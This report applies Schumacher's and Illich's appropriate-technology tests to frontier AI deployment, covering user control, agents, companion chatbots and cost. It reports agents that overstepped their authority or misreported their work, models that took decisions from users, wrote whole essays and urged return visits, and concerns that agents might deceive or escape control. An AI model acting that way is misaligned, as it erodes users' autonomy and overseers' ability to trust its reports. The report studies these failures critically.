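# Convivial and Appropriate Technology Criteria for Frontier AI Deployment

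## The movement, its authors and what an AI deployment decision is

Appropriate technology is technology chosen to fit the means, skills and needs of the people who will use it. The term also refers to the movement that promoted it from the 1960s on, first in aid work in Asia, Africa and Latin America and later in rich countries too. Its supporters held that societies can choose among technologies, and that the largest or newest machine is often the wrong choice. The movement's best-known arguments are in two books published in 1973, *Small is Beautiful* by the economist E. F. Schumacher and *Tools for Conviviality* by the Catholic priest and social critic Ivan Illich.

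Both men proposed tests of who controls a technology, how large an organisation it requires, and how far its users come to depend on its supplier. Price and performance figures leave these matters out. Hospitals, school systems, governments and AI companies now face the same matters when they decide whether and how to deploy AI.

### Schumacher and intermediate technology

Schumacher (1911–77) was a German who settled in Britain before the Second World War. He worked for twenty years as an economist at the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, and came to development through short trips abroad. Leonard (2022), in *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*, describes his time in Burma as a United Nations consultant during the first three months of 1955. He assessed a national plan in which American consultants proposed dams, coal mines, a road network and industrial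 farming. His official evaluation was restrained, but he privately wrote a paper condemning the plan for what it would probably do to a Buddhist society.

Schumacher drew the economic half of the argument from India. In papers for Indian audiences from 1961 on, he described countries with two levels of technology, the bullock cart and the jet engine, and nothing in between. Cheap goods from the modern enclaves put village producers out of business instead of making the villages richer, and the people who lost their living moved to cities that had no work for them. Schumacher concluded that poor regions needed "workplaces, literally millions of workplaces", and that factories designed for countries with plenty of capital and few spare workers could never supply them. He proposed intermediate technology, meaning equipment that was more productive than traditional tools, far cheaper than modern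 industrial plant, and simple enough for local people to run and repair.

Most of Schumacher's fellow economists disliked the idea. Leonard recounts that at a 1964 development conference in Cambridge, the economist Nicholas Kaldor, a wartime colleague, told Schumacher that such equipment would waste scarce capital and produce uncompetitive goods. Many of the Indian and African delegates also dismissed the idea and asked for the most advanced technology available. The movement faced both objections from then on.

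Schumacher went ahead anyway, and in May 1965 he, his coal board assistant George McRobie and Julia Porter of the African Development Trust formed the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG) with about twenty volunteers. An article by Schumacher in *The Observer* that August won the idea wider support. The group began operating from a tiny office in London's Covent Garden in 1966, which many histories give as its founding year. It has called itself Practical Action since 2005. Its first substantial publication, *Tools for Progress* (1967), was a catalogue of small-scale equipment, much of it worked by hand or drawn by animals, with a British supplier named for each item. The catalogue sold 7,000 copies. It also carried advertisements for artificial fertiliser and for greenhouse smoke-bombs containing DDT, so the early movement was not yet an environmental one in any strict sense.

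The group's first completed project overseas, in Zambia in 1972, is typical of its reasoning. Zambian egg producers wanted cartons made from waste paper. According to *Appropriate Measures*, an essay by Jackie Brown and Philippe Mesly in Real Life, the smallest machine on the market had to make a million cartons a month to cover its costs, but Zambia needed only about a million a year, so ITDG designed a smaller machine.

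Schumacher's salaried work at the coal board conflicted with his ideas about technology. He helped to plan pit closures and the mechanisation of the mines that stayed open. Miners told interviewers that the new cutting machines spared them the hardest labour, but that they had lost their autonomy because their work had to fit the machine. They also said its noise drowned out the cracking sounds that used to warn them of danger. Output per man reflected the gain but none of these losses, which were the kind Schumacher wanted people to consider when choosing a technology.

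### One movement, two streams

Peterson (2008), in *Appropriate Technology*, traces the movement to two related critiques. The first was that industrial technology exported to poor countries cost too much, employed too few people and depended on roads, power supplies and technical knowledge that those countries lacked. The second was that large-scale technology in industrial countries used up natural resources, concentrated economic and political power and took the skill out of work. The phrase "appropriate technology" therefore came to mean different things in different places. For Varma, in *E. F. Schumacher*, small-scale technology meant jobs in the South and a less damaged environment in the North.

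ITDG led the southern stream. The northern stream was shaped by the environmental movement, 1960s protest politics and, after 1973, the price of oil, and it concentrated on energy, food and housing. In *An Introduction to AT*, the journalist Greene (1978) found it spreading fast: California had a state Office of Appropriate Technology, Schumacher had filled halls across the country and met President Carter, and one directory listed some 200 American projects and organisations. The New Alchemy Institute on Cape Cod was trying to supply a family's food, energy and shelter under one roof for the price of an ordinary new house.

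The main American institution was the National Center for Appropriate Technology (NCAT) in Butte, Montana, which the federal Community Services Administration funded in 1976 with $3 million. Its brief was to help low-income Americans, so the movement does not divide neatly into a southern stream about poverty and a northern one about the environment. According to NCAT's *Our History*, the centre made about 360 small grants to community groups between 1977 and 1981, worth a total of $2.7 million, or roughly $7,500 each. It still operates, mainly in farming and energy. By 1984 there were more than 1,000 appropriate technology organisations worldwide, but the movement lost most of its influence soon afterwards.

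*Technology Choice* (Willoughby, 1990), a book-length critique of the movement, treats "appropriate" technology as a way of choosing devices by how well they fit the place, the people and the institutions around them. Outsiders often took the word to mean small or simple. Peterson explains that where groundwater lies within ten metres of the surface, a village can use a hand or treadle pump, which local people can mend. Where the water is deeper, the village needs an electric pump, even if its advisers prefer simple machines.

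A harder case comes from India, where A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues studied digesters, tanks that turn dung into cooking gas. Willoughby reports that in districts with feudal landholding, the smaller digesters widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants. Larger ones, which groups of peasants would own and run together, promised the poor more, so choosing the smaller digesters for their size alone would have been a mistake. The movement's criteria usually rule out some options and leave several acceptable, and a similar standard for AI would probably do the same.

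### Illich's question was a different one

Illich (1926–2002) came to technology from the study of institutions. He directed the Center for Intercultural Documentation, a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. Cayley's *Ivan Illich* describes how he withdrew from Church service after the Vatican banned the centre, and turned to education, medicine and law. The centre's research in the late 1960s dealt with schooling, and Illich then moved on to health care and transport. He concluded that all three followed one pattern, in which a service organised on industrial lines helps people up to a point, then begins to frustrate its own purpose as it grows further. *Tools for Conviviality* grew out of seminars at the centre in the summer of 1972.

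In that book, "tool" covers schools and hospitals as well as hand drills and motorways. A convivial tool is one that people can easily use, as much or as little as they wish, for purposes they choose, and a convivial society is "a modern society of responsibly limited tools". Illich wanted limits on services as well as goods. He argued that past a certain point, it no longer matters whether individuals, a corporation or the state owns an enterprise, because no form of management can make the damage serve a social purpose.

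Schumacher asked what equipment a poor region can afford and run, while Illich asked what limits a society should set on its tools. An engineer, a lender or an aid agency can act on an answer to Schumacher's question without anyone passing a law. Acting on an answer to Illich's question requires a political decision, and a good part of his book deals with how people might reach one, including through legal procedure. A new machine may pass Schumacher's test because a clinic can afford, staff and repair it, even in a country where medicine as a whole has already grown too far by Illich's standards.

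The contrast fits the two projects better than the two men. Illich also cared about poor countries, and hoped that two-thirds of humanity could still avoid going through the industrial age. Leonard shows that Schumacher spent the later 1960s writing essays against economic growth and the worship of efficiency. But readers often thought he was recommending new gadgets for small businesses, according to Real Life, and it is mainly engineers who have kept his ideas in use.

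### The AI side in plain terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company sets by training the model on text, images and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months.

Usually the company keeps a model's parameters on its own servers, runs the model there and answers customers' requests over the internet. It can therefore alter the model, raise the price, turn a customer away or retire the product. If a model is open-weight, anyone with powerful enough machines can download its parameters and run it themselves. The company that published it cannot take those copies back.

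An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the world, with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot might draft a letter for a benefits clerk, who reads it and decides whether to send it. An agent might look up the claim, write the letter, send it and update the file.

This report distinguishes three parties. The developer builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use. An affected person is someone who does not operate the system but is the subject or target of its actions. If a hospital uses a model to rank the patients in its emergency waiting room, the AI company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the patients are the affected people. A nurse reads the ranking and can overrule it, but the patients have chosen neither the system nor the supplier. With a village pump, these roles mostly overlap because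 the people who work the handle also drink the water.

### Three decisions that go by the name of deployment

"Deployment" covers at least three decisions, which different bodies take on different grounds.

An AI deployment decision is a developer's choice about whether to release a model and on what terms. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to general customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

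An organisation decides whether to adopt an AI system for its own work and who may use it. In September 2026 the Los Angeles school district announced a moratorium on generative AI use by all its students, while New York City's ban applied only through middle school, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). Neither district's policy covered what children may do at home.

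A government decides whether to permit or forbid a use by anyone in its territory. Utah allowed a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review reported its conditions that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and check a weekly sample after that.

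Schumacher's question best suits the adopting organisation, which has to pay for the system, staff it and cope when it fails. Illich's question suits the government. Release by a developer also has a precedent in the movement, since ITDG was in a developer's position when it found every egg-carton machine on the market too big and designed a smaller one. Each decision narrows the next, so a hospital can choose only among the systems that developers have released and the law allows.

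A few researchers have begun to argue that tests written for pumps, cars and schools can guide AI deployment decisions. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025) draws on Illich to help design chat systems that support human relationships. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and divides AI by his standard: a specialised system that people use to solve a particular problem can be convivial, but an autonomous agent that takes decisions on their behalf cannot. This distinction would not help a hospital choose between two specialised systems, or help a ministry decide how much checking by physicians is enough.

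Mitcham (2023), in *Postscript*, quotes the philosopher Jean Robert, a friend of Illich, on how Illich came to think that the age of tools had ended and that people now lived inside systems. On Robert's account, a tool is compatible with freedom as long as people can both take it up and put it down. A school district can still stop using a chatbot by announcing a moratorium. It is much less certain that a hospital could do the same after running its admissions through a company's servers for some years.

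## User control and whose purposes a tool serves

Illich's idea of control includes being able to stop using a tool, as a school district does when it bans a chatbot. He set out the other parts of the idea in a few lines in the second chapter of *Tools for Conviviality*. The usual summary, that people should control their tools, leaves out several of them.

### Illich's definition

Illich treated conviviality as a matter of degree. Besides easy use, as much or as little as people wish and for purposes they choose, he listed four conditions:

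- The tool is open to anybody, and the user needs no certificate.
- One person's use does not stop others from using it equally.
- Its existence does not oblige anyone to use it.
- Users can express their own meaning through what they do with it.

Some of these conditions concern the tool, and others concern whoever controls access to it. A dentist's drill lends itself to convivial use, but the law reserves it for licensed dentists. Illich thought such restrictions were usually an abuse, and that they no more change the nature of the drill than a murder changes the nature of a knife.

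Illich uses "tool" broadly, to include school curricula, marriage laws and any system that produces "decisions". A person may master such a tool or be, in his words, "passively acted upon" by it.

Illich's example of a convivial institution is the telephone. Anyone with a coin could call the person of their choice, and no official could decide in advance what they said. The network needed advanced engineering and central administration, but Illich still considered it convivial. He said the same of the postal service and a typical Mexican market, although the market needs hardly any technology.

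Illich contrasts the jet pilot with a ploughman, who adds his own strength to that of his oxen. The pilot supplies almost none of the aircraft's power and follows data that a computer has processed. Illich supposed that the pilot was still in the cockpit because nobody had built a good enough computer, or because the unions insisted. He wrote that people needed "tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them".

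Illich did not want the conditions applied mechanically. In his view, a convivial society could keep trains, which run on fixed tracks to a timetable, and even television, as long as they did not crowd out tools people direct themselves. A system that fails a condition therefore needs a justification, and people need other tools alongside it that they do control.

In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher asked engineers for equipment that was cheap, suited to small-scale use and compatible with people's need for creativity. He distinguished machines that increase a worker's skill from machines that take over the skilled part and leave the worker to serve them. This requirement overlaps with Illich's condition about expressing meaning, but a tool can satisfy Illich's condition and still fail Schumacher's. For example, a translator who asks a model for a first draft gets what she wanted, but she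 may then spend her days correcting drafts.

### How a chatbot fares

The best case for calling a chatbot convivial is that the user has little to learn. People can type an ordinary sentence without a manual or course, and stop whenever they like. Most models require no certificate, though organisations must apply to use some, such as Claude Mythos 5.2. People can use a chatbot for nearly as many purposes as a telephone call. A tenant can draft a complaint to a landlord, and a patient can get help with a letter full of medical terms.

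Software is probably the most striking example. A shopkeeper who wanted a program to track her stock once had to buy what companies sold, hire a programmer or spend months learning to code. Now she can describe what she wants, have a model write it and ask for changes until it suits her shop. Illich hoped for science that "enlarges the range of each person's competence, control, and initiative", and this use of a model seems to do that.

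The first objection is that the supplier controls how the tool behaves. A telephone company carried whatever callers said, but the company behind a chatbot decides which requests the model declines, how much it flatters, and whether it answers a personal question with advice or with a list of considerations. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can change any of this overnight. This power fits Illich's description of industrial tools, which "allow their designers to determine the meaning and expectations of others".

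Whether users understand how a chatbot works matters less for their control over it than whether they can tell when it has failed. Few callers understood a telephone exchange, and Illich never required them to, but they could hear when a line was bad. A chatbot's wrong answer often reads exactly like a right one. Users who can't tell the difference can choose what to use the chatbot for, but they can't find out whether it has served that purpose.

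Whether people are obliged to use a chatbot, and whether one person's use interferes with another's, depends mostly on how people and organisations use it. An employer may require staff to use one, or a council may close its enquiry desk and leave residents no other way to ask questions. Illich complained of "untiring computers" that tied up telephone lines and kept people from talking. An applicant who uses a model to send five hundred job applications similarly gets in the way of other applicants.

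A chatbot therefore meets the conditions about access better than most professional services do. Whether it meets the conditions about purpose and meaning depends on how the model behaves in use, which researchers have begun to measure.

### What models do with their users' purposes

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used *HumanAgencyBench* to test 25 models for six behaviours they saw as supporting human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting in the world. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and graded them. The team kept the best 2,000 and chose a varied set of 500 from those. Another model then marked each tested model's replies out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

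| Behaviour | The imaginary user's message | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A question that lacks a crucial fact | Asking for the fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an odd personal value and an ordinary benefit such as money | Accepting the user's value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false statement | Correcting it unprompted | 39.6% |
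| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision | Leaving it to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A study question, with a request for guidance only | Guiding without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the model become, say, a partner or financial adviser | Declining and explaining its limits | 33.0% |

Scores differed widely between developers and between versions from the same company. Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user, averaging 59.5% compared with 17.8% for xAI's, and worst at accepting unusual values, at 25.1%. Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12% and 24%. Users had no say in this change, which supports the objection about suppliers.

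The marking is imperfect but usable. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. The marking model's agreement with their average was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

Some of the six behaviours conflict with Illich's definition. A model scores well if it withholds a decision from a user who pleads for one, but a telephone that refused to connect a call for the caller's own good would be less convivial. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that following instructions can conflict with supporting agency, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The tests on unusual values give deployers the most direct evidence on Illich's condition about purpose, because they only require the model to accept what the user cares about.

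These tests use a single message and reply, so they miss pressure that builds up over a conversation. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns between ten models and simulated users. A language model played each user and was instructed to push for a failure, and another judged whether a given behaviour had occurred. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided harmful ones in only 53.1%. On agency and purpose, they showed desirable behaviours in 56.0% and avoided harmful ones in 43.9%. On learning, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%.

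Creative work was among the strongest areas, with desirable behaviour in 80.5% of conversations. Models offered alternatives and refined ideas while keeping to the user's intent, so they can apparently leave the room for creativity that Schumacher wanted. But when one simulated student, short of time, asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline and then pressed harder, the model wrote the entire essay.

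Another simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a stable job against a better one in another city. The model first suggested a way to compare them. When the user grew impatient with conditional advice, it replied, "Turn down this offer." All these simulated users were trying to elicit a failure, so a deployer cannot use the results to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

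The results also suggest that a deployer may have to choose between a model that it controls and one that treats users better. *Convivial Fabrication* (Batra, Zunder and colleagues, 2026), a study of craft tools, cites a researcher who considers free and open-source software convivial, unlike closed products such as Microsoft Office. By that reasoning, a hospital gains control by downloading an open-weight model, because no supplier can alter its copy. But in the tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, three of the four open-weight models were worse at avoiding harmful behaviour than all six proprietary ones, and the fourth narrowly beat only Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two of the four are fairly small, so size may explain part of the gap.

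*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Some people sent messages that the model had drafted for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

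In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more approval than average. Deployers who rely on satisfaction scores will therefore miss the problem and may even reward it.

All three studies examine the conversations themselves. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes also measuring the effects on users, by comparing users with and without an agent's support and checking whether repeated help leaves them more or less able to act alone.

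### The argument that only tools can be convivial

Daniel O'Neill and colleagues, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, offer deployers a simpler rule, which is to prefer tools to agents. They start from Illich's distinction between industrial tools, which create dependency, and convivial tools, which users control and which increase their autonomy. They then draw a similar distinction between specialised "tool AI", which extends human agency, and "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf and so replaces their agency. They conclude that only tool AI can be convivial and that society should prioritise it.

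O'Neill and colleagues also support this policy on safety grounds, because agents might deceive people or permanently escape human control. They point to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. The safety argument could hold even if the argument from Illich failed.

Illich would probably have sympathised with the argument. He thought the industrial age went wrong by trying to replace slaves with machines, and an AI agent that runs its owner's errands is close to that kind of machine. But the division conflates how specialised a system is with who makes the decisions. A general chatbot that only answers questions is neither specialised nor autonomous, while a system that only approves or refuses loans is highly specialised and still makes decisions.

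The premise that tools leave human agency intact is also open to doubt. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it does not produce or maintain itself, has no goals of its own, and is not fully the source of its interactions with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks". Yet they also hold that a person who works with one can come to form intentions partly through it, to a degree no earlier instrument made possible. If they are right, a mere tool can still change what its user sets out to do.

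### Delegating to an agent

Suppose the manager of a charity asks an AI agent to reconcile a year of accounts. She chose the task and can stop the agent at any moment, but it takes hundreds of steps on a bank's website and in a spreadsheet, and she cannot follow them all.

Studies of people in her position report problems with both their oversight and the agents' behavior. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read the usual log of steps missed small but consequential errors, though a redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers first asked 12 people about their everyday use of AI and found that they often let their oversight lapse without realizing it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on users' accounts, including some of agents that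 overstepped their authority or misreported what they had done.

Her control depends more on judging the result than on following the steps. She can compare the finished accounts with the bank's closing balance and a sample of receipts. If she asked the same agent to pick ten of the charity's forty grant applicants for interview, she would have no comparable check unless she read the applications herself. She would then be closer to Illich's jet pilot, nominally in charge but dependent on data processed by a computer. Because the agent is the same in both cases, a rule against agents would prohibit a good use along with a doubtful one.

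Everyday life suggests that people can hand over a decision without giving up control, though O'Neill and colleagues could answer that some control is always lost. A company director who lets an assistant run her diary remains in charge, as does a house buyer who leaves the contract to a lawyer. *Convivial Conversational Agents*, by the design researchers Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters, supplies a theoretical basis for this view. It draws on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation that defines autonomy as willingness, so people who willingly let someone else take over a matter remain autonomous. Sharma and colleagues likewise regard deference as harmless in itself but damaging when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with their own values.

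However, the comparison with lawyers assumes a lot. A client can ask for reasons and can take the case elsewhere. The lawyer owes the client loyalty, must avoid conflicts of interest and can lose the right to practise. Sharma and colleagues describe medicine similarly, as a field where doctors control access to drugs and know far more than their patients, so the profession requires ethical training and makes patient autonomy a central principle. An AI agent, by contrast, works within limits that its developer has set, and no professional body can bar it from practising. Illich would also have objected to the comparison, because he distrusted professions that reserve tools for themselves and did not see total dependence on a lawyer as freedom.

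Some evidence suggests that people learn to direct agents much as they would staff. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic studied millions of interactions and found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. In the longest sessions, they let it run for more than forty minutes. But interrupting helps only with errors that people notice, and the oversight studies suggest that they miss some serious ones.

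Delegation seems compatible with Illich's definition if users choose to hand over the task, can judge the result, and can stop the agent and take the work back. Whether these conditions hold depends on the arrangement between the person and the system, so the deployer has to check them for each task rather than rely on the product's label.

### A companion chatbot

A companion chatbot, which people use for conversation and affection, makes no decisions for them and does nothing outside the chat, so it is closer to O'Neill's tools than to his agents. It also appears to meet Illich's conditions, since a lonely person can choose to use it for company and talk to it as seldom as they like.

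Illich's condition that people can use a tool "as seldom as they like" assumes that the wish to use it is their own. A chatbot that influences that wish can meet the condition as worded and still defeat its purpose. In tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, models refrained from inviting the user to continue or return in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations, and from using pet names and endearments in 13.3%. Under pressure from a user who felt that her sister did not listen, Gemini 3.7 Flash presented itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". On a set of tests about emotional dependence, models showed the desirable behaviours in 66.7% of conversations with simulated adults but only 58.9% with simulated teenagers.

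AI companions need not refuse to provide companionship. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that some people would find a model built for that role appropriate, even though it would score badly on their test of social boundaries. Illich left the choice of purpose to the user, and company is a legitimate one. A companion can keep someone company without urging them to return, so a developer or deployer can remove the urging without changing the purpose.

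### When the affected person is not the user

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to sort benefit claims into those to pay at once and those to investigate. The caseworker finds the model easy to use and can overrule it. It is specialised and helps her solve a specific problem, so it counts as a tool by O'Neill's division. The claimant did not choose the model, cannot decline it and cannot use it for her own purposes. If it sorts her claim wrongly, she may wait weeks for money. For her, it is one of those systems for producing "decisions" that act upon people.

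Read literally, Illich's conditions protect a tool's users but not the claimant. But he also wrote that a convivial society should give each member the freest possible access to its tools, and limit this freedom only for the sake of another member's equal freedom. On that principle, the office has to consider the claimant as well as the caseworker. It could let her see and correct the facts the model used, and ask for a person to handle the claim without losing her place in the queue. It would also have to say honestly whether it bought the system to pay people correctly or to pay fewer of them.

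The two kinds of control can conflict. Letting a caseworker disregard the model for any reason gives the caseworker more freedom but exposes the claimant more to the caseworker's prejudices. A legal duty of human oversight also gives control to an official, and it helps the claimant only if the official uses that control on her behalf. Benchmarks that measure support for the user's agency would not cover her, because she never takes part in the conversation.

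### Designing for the people around the user

A tool can affect people close to the user. Calvo and Peters, who work on technology for people with dementia, worry about how a conversational agent affects a household. An agent that reminds a patient to take medicine may help the patient while relatives and carers gradually withdraw. Researchers who interviewed only the patient would miss this withdrawal and conclude that the agent had succeeded.

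They recommend that designers study the group as well as the individual, find out how automation affects relationships between people, and involve patients, carers and families throughout the design. They also recommend looking for ways automation could extend the reach of human carers before trying to automate their tasks. As an example, they cite a set of mindfulness exercises for a voice assistant, which people with early dementia do together with their carers.

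Measurement is the weak part of the proposal. Calvo and Peters suggest questionnaires from self-determination theory, which ask people how willing, capable and connected to others they feel. These rely on self-reports from individuals and cannot show how a family as a whole is doing. Calvo and Peters know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's sense.

Calvo and Peters nevertheless think that health services have good reason to try such agents. Britain has nearly one million people with dementia, so a support scheme with one case officer for every 40 patients would need 25,000 officers. They doubt that the country could pay for, or even find, that many. But they also point to India, Brazil and Peru, where health services reached more people by training community health workers for roles that require less expertise. They accept that in some places the best solution will be more people and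 no agent.

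## Scale and how large or costly a tool may be

Calvo and Peters compared agents with case officers partly by what a country can afford. Schumacher made affordability a separate test and gave it a unit of measurement. Illich also wanted limits on scale, but he looked for the point where a tool's growth begins to defeat its purpose. A cheap tool may spread well past Illich's limit, while an expensive one may stay within it.

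### Equipment cost per workplace

Schumacher measured the level of a technology by the cost of equipment per job. He called the traditional technology of a poor country a £1 technology and that of rich countries a £1,000 technology. He wanted a £100 technology between the two. The figures were symbolic, and he put the real cost of a modern industrial workplace at about £2,000.

This measure does not depend on the size of the firm. In his view, a small workshop whose workplaces cost £2,000 each was just as unsuitable for a poor district as a large factory whose workplaces cost the same.

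Schumacher suggested that the equipment for an average workplace should cost no more than an able industrial worker earns in a year. At that ratio, someone who saves a month's earnings every year can buy a workplace in twelve years. If the equipment costs ten years' earnings, the saving takes 120 years, and ownership stays with people who are already rich. He based this rule of thumb on a rough observation about rich countries and wrote that it was "probably" the limit.

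The number of jobs a country can create is its investment fund divided by the cost per workplace. The Schumacher Center for New Economics' *Unemployment and Productivity (Guide to Chapter 14)* quotes a calculation Schumacher made for India in a 1971 talk. He assumed that India could set aside 5% of a national income of £15,000 million each year for ten years, a total of £7,500 million. At £150 per workplace, the fund pays for five million new jobs a year, and at £1,500 for half a million. At £5,000 it pays for 150,000, although Schumacher said 170,000. Other economists attacked the calculation for leaving out how much each worker produces.

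### Illich's two watersheds

Illich thought that institutions pass two turning points, or watersheds, as they grow. At the first, new knowledge solves a clearly stated problem and people can measure the improvement. Past the second, further growth defeats the purpose the institution was built for.

Medicine was his main example. He dated its first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Many of the gains came from cheap things people could use themselves, such as soap, clean water, aspirin and toothbrushes. He dated the second watershed to the mid-1950s. By then, he argued, medicine was causing illness itself, including drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from X-rays before birth. More and more money went on prolonging the lives of very sick people, while relatives who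 had once looked after them were shut out.

To put his definition in an economist's terms, let *W(x)* be the well-being of most people when a society has an amount *x* of professional medicine. The second watershed comes near as each extra unit of medicine adds less to *W*, and society has passed it when an extra unit makes *W* fall. Because the definition concerns only the next unit, a country past the watershed may still be far better off than it would be with no doctors, so the remedy is to cut back the harmful part. Illich pointed to China, where a medical college reported that a million lay health workers had reached an acceptable standard after short courses.

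The date of the second watershed, 1955, is hard to defend because life expectancy in rich countries went on rising for decades afterward. Illich could reply that people were sick for many of the added years, and that loneliness, frustration and social control should also count as harms. But he conceded that society has no quantitative standard for adding up such harms. Without one, nobody can show that medicine passed its second watershed in 1955 rather than 1985, or that it has passed it at all. Illich said that his argument did not depend on the exact years, but it does depend on some way of telling whether the harm from further growth exceeds the benefit.

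### The speed of a car once its cost is counted

Transport was an easier case for Illich because the benefit and much of the burden can both be measured in hours. In *Energy and Equity*, Illich (1973) estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car. This included driving, parking and sitting in traffic, as well as working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. He travelled 7,500 miles a year, or about 4.7 miles for each of those hours, which is a little faster than walking.

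The general formula is:

*effective speed = miles travelled ÷ (hours spent with the car + yearly cost ÷ hourly pay)*

Illich gave no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, but the formula shows why a faster car would hardly help. If the man averages 25 miles per hour on the road, he drives for 300 hours and spends the other 1,300 mostly on earning the money to pay for the car. If his car could cover the distance instantly, his effective speed would rise only to 5.8 miles per hour. If instead his pay doubled and all 1,300 hours were working time, it would rise to 7.9. The result therefore depends heavily on income, and a well-paid driver gains much more from a car than a poor one.

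The comparison with walking is less fair than it looks, because the walkers cover much less distance. Illich wrote that people in countries without a transport industry manage the same speed on foot, and spend only 3 to 8% of their society's time on traffic, compared with 28% in America. If those are shares of a sixteen-hour waking day, the walkers spend between 175 and 470 hours a year walking. At three or four miles per hour, they cover between 500 and 1,900 miles, at most a quarter of the American's distance.

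Whether the car has failed depends on what the other 5,600 miles or more are worth. An economist would count most of them as a benefit, since people chose to make the trips. Illich thought cars had forced many of these trips on people by moving shops, clinics and jobs out of walking range. The calculation can't settle this because it averages over all driving, while the second watershed concerns the effect of adding more driving.

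### Whether anyone can find the limit in advance

Illich put the critical speed for transport at about 15 miles per hour, above which he thought equality declined and people had less time. In the same essay, he accepted a public system with top speeds of 25 miles per hour. He claimed to know only the order of magnitude. Analysis could find the range for a limit, but a community would have to choose the number through politics, by deciding how much inequality and hurry to accept in return for speed.

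All of Illich's examples are retrospective. He identified medicine's second watershed almost twenty years after the date he gave it, and he worked out the effects of speed from a century of railways and cars. Willoughby gives a reason to expect such delays. The people who choose a technology usually get poor and late information about its effects, and by then they may have invested so much that the technology is hard to change.

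Some limits are easier to foresee than others. An organisation can count the time and money spent on a tool from the first day, whereas nobody could have counted drug-resistant infections before doctors had used antibiotics widely.

Suppose a housing office receives 100 complaints a week and spends 30 minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. Tenants then start writing complaints with a chatbot, and the number rises to 300 a week. The office buys its own AI system, which cuts the work to 12 minutes per complaint, but it now spends 60 hours a week on them. Some of the new complaints will come from tenants who had good cause but could never write a convincing letter before, and they benefit from the change. Other complaints will have little substance. Tracking total hours and repairs made, rather than only minutes per reply, can help the office tell which kind it is mostly getting.

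An organisation can therefore choose a few totals to track before it starts, and decide what result would make it stop expanding, without having to predict a watershed. Utah's acne pilot has fixed stages at which physicians check less, and a rule in Illich's spirit would also fix the results that require them to check more.

### What AI costs per workplace

Schumacher's measure is easier to apply. A deployer can get AI in three main ways: pay a subscription for each worker, pay a developer for metered use, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

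Developers publish their metered prices and charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens that it reads and $20 per million that it writes (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs $1 and $3 if the customer runs it on Amazon's servers.

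In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien measured the cost of a real job in which his agent turns a podcast transcript into titles, a summary and checked links. One run cost $1.04 with Opus 5.5 and between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo. He also found that customers pay for reasoning they never see. In one step, the agent wrote 4,749 tokens to produce about 300 visible ones.

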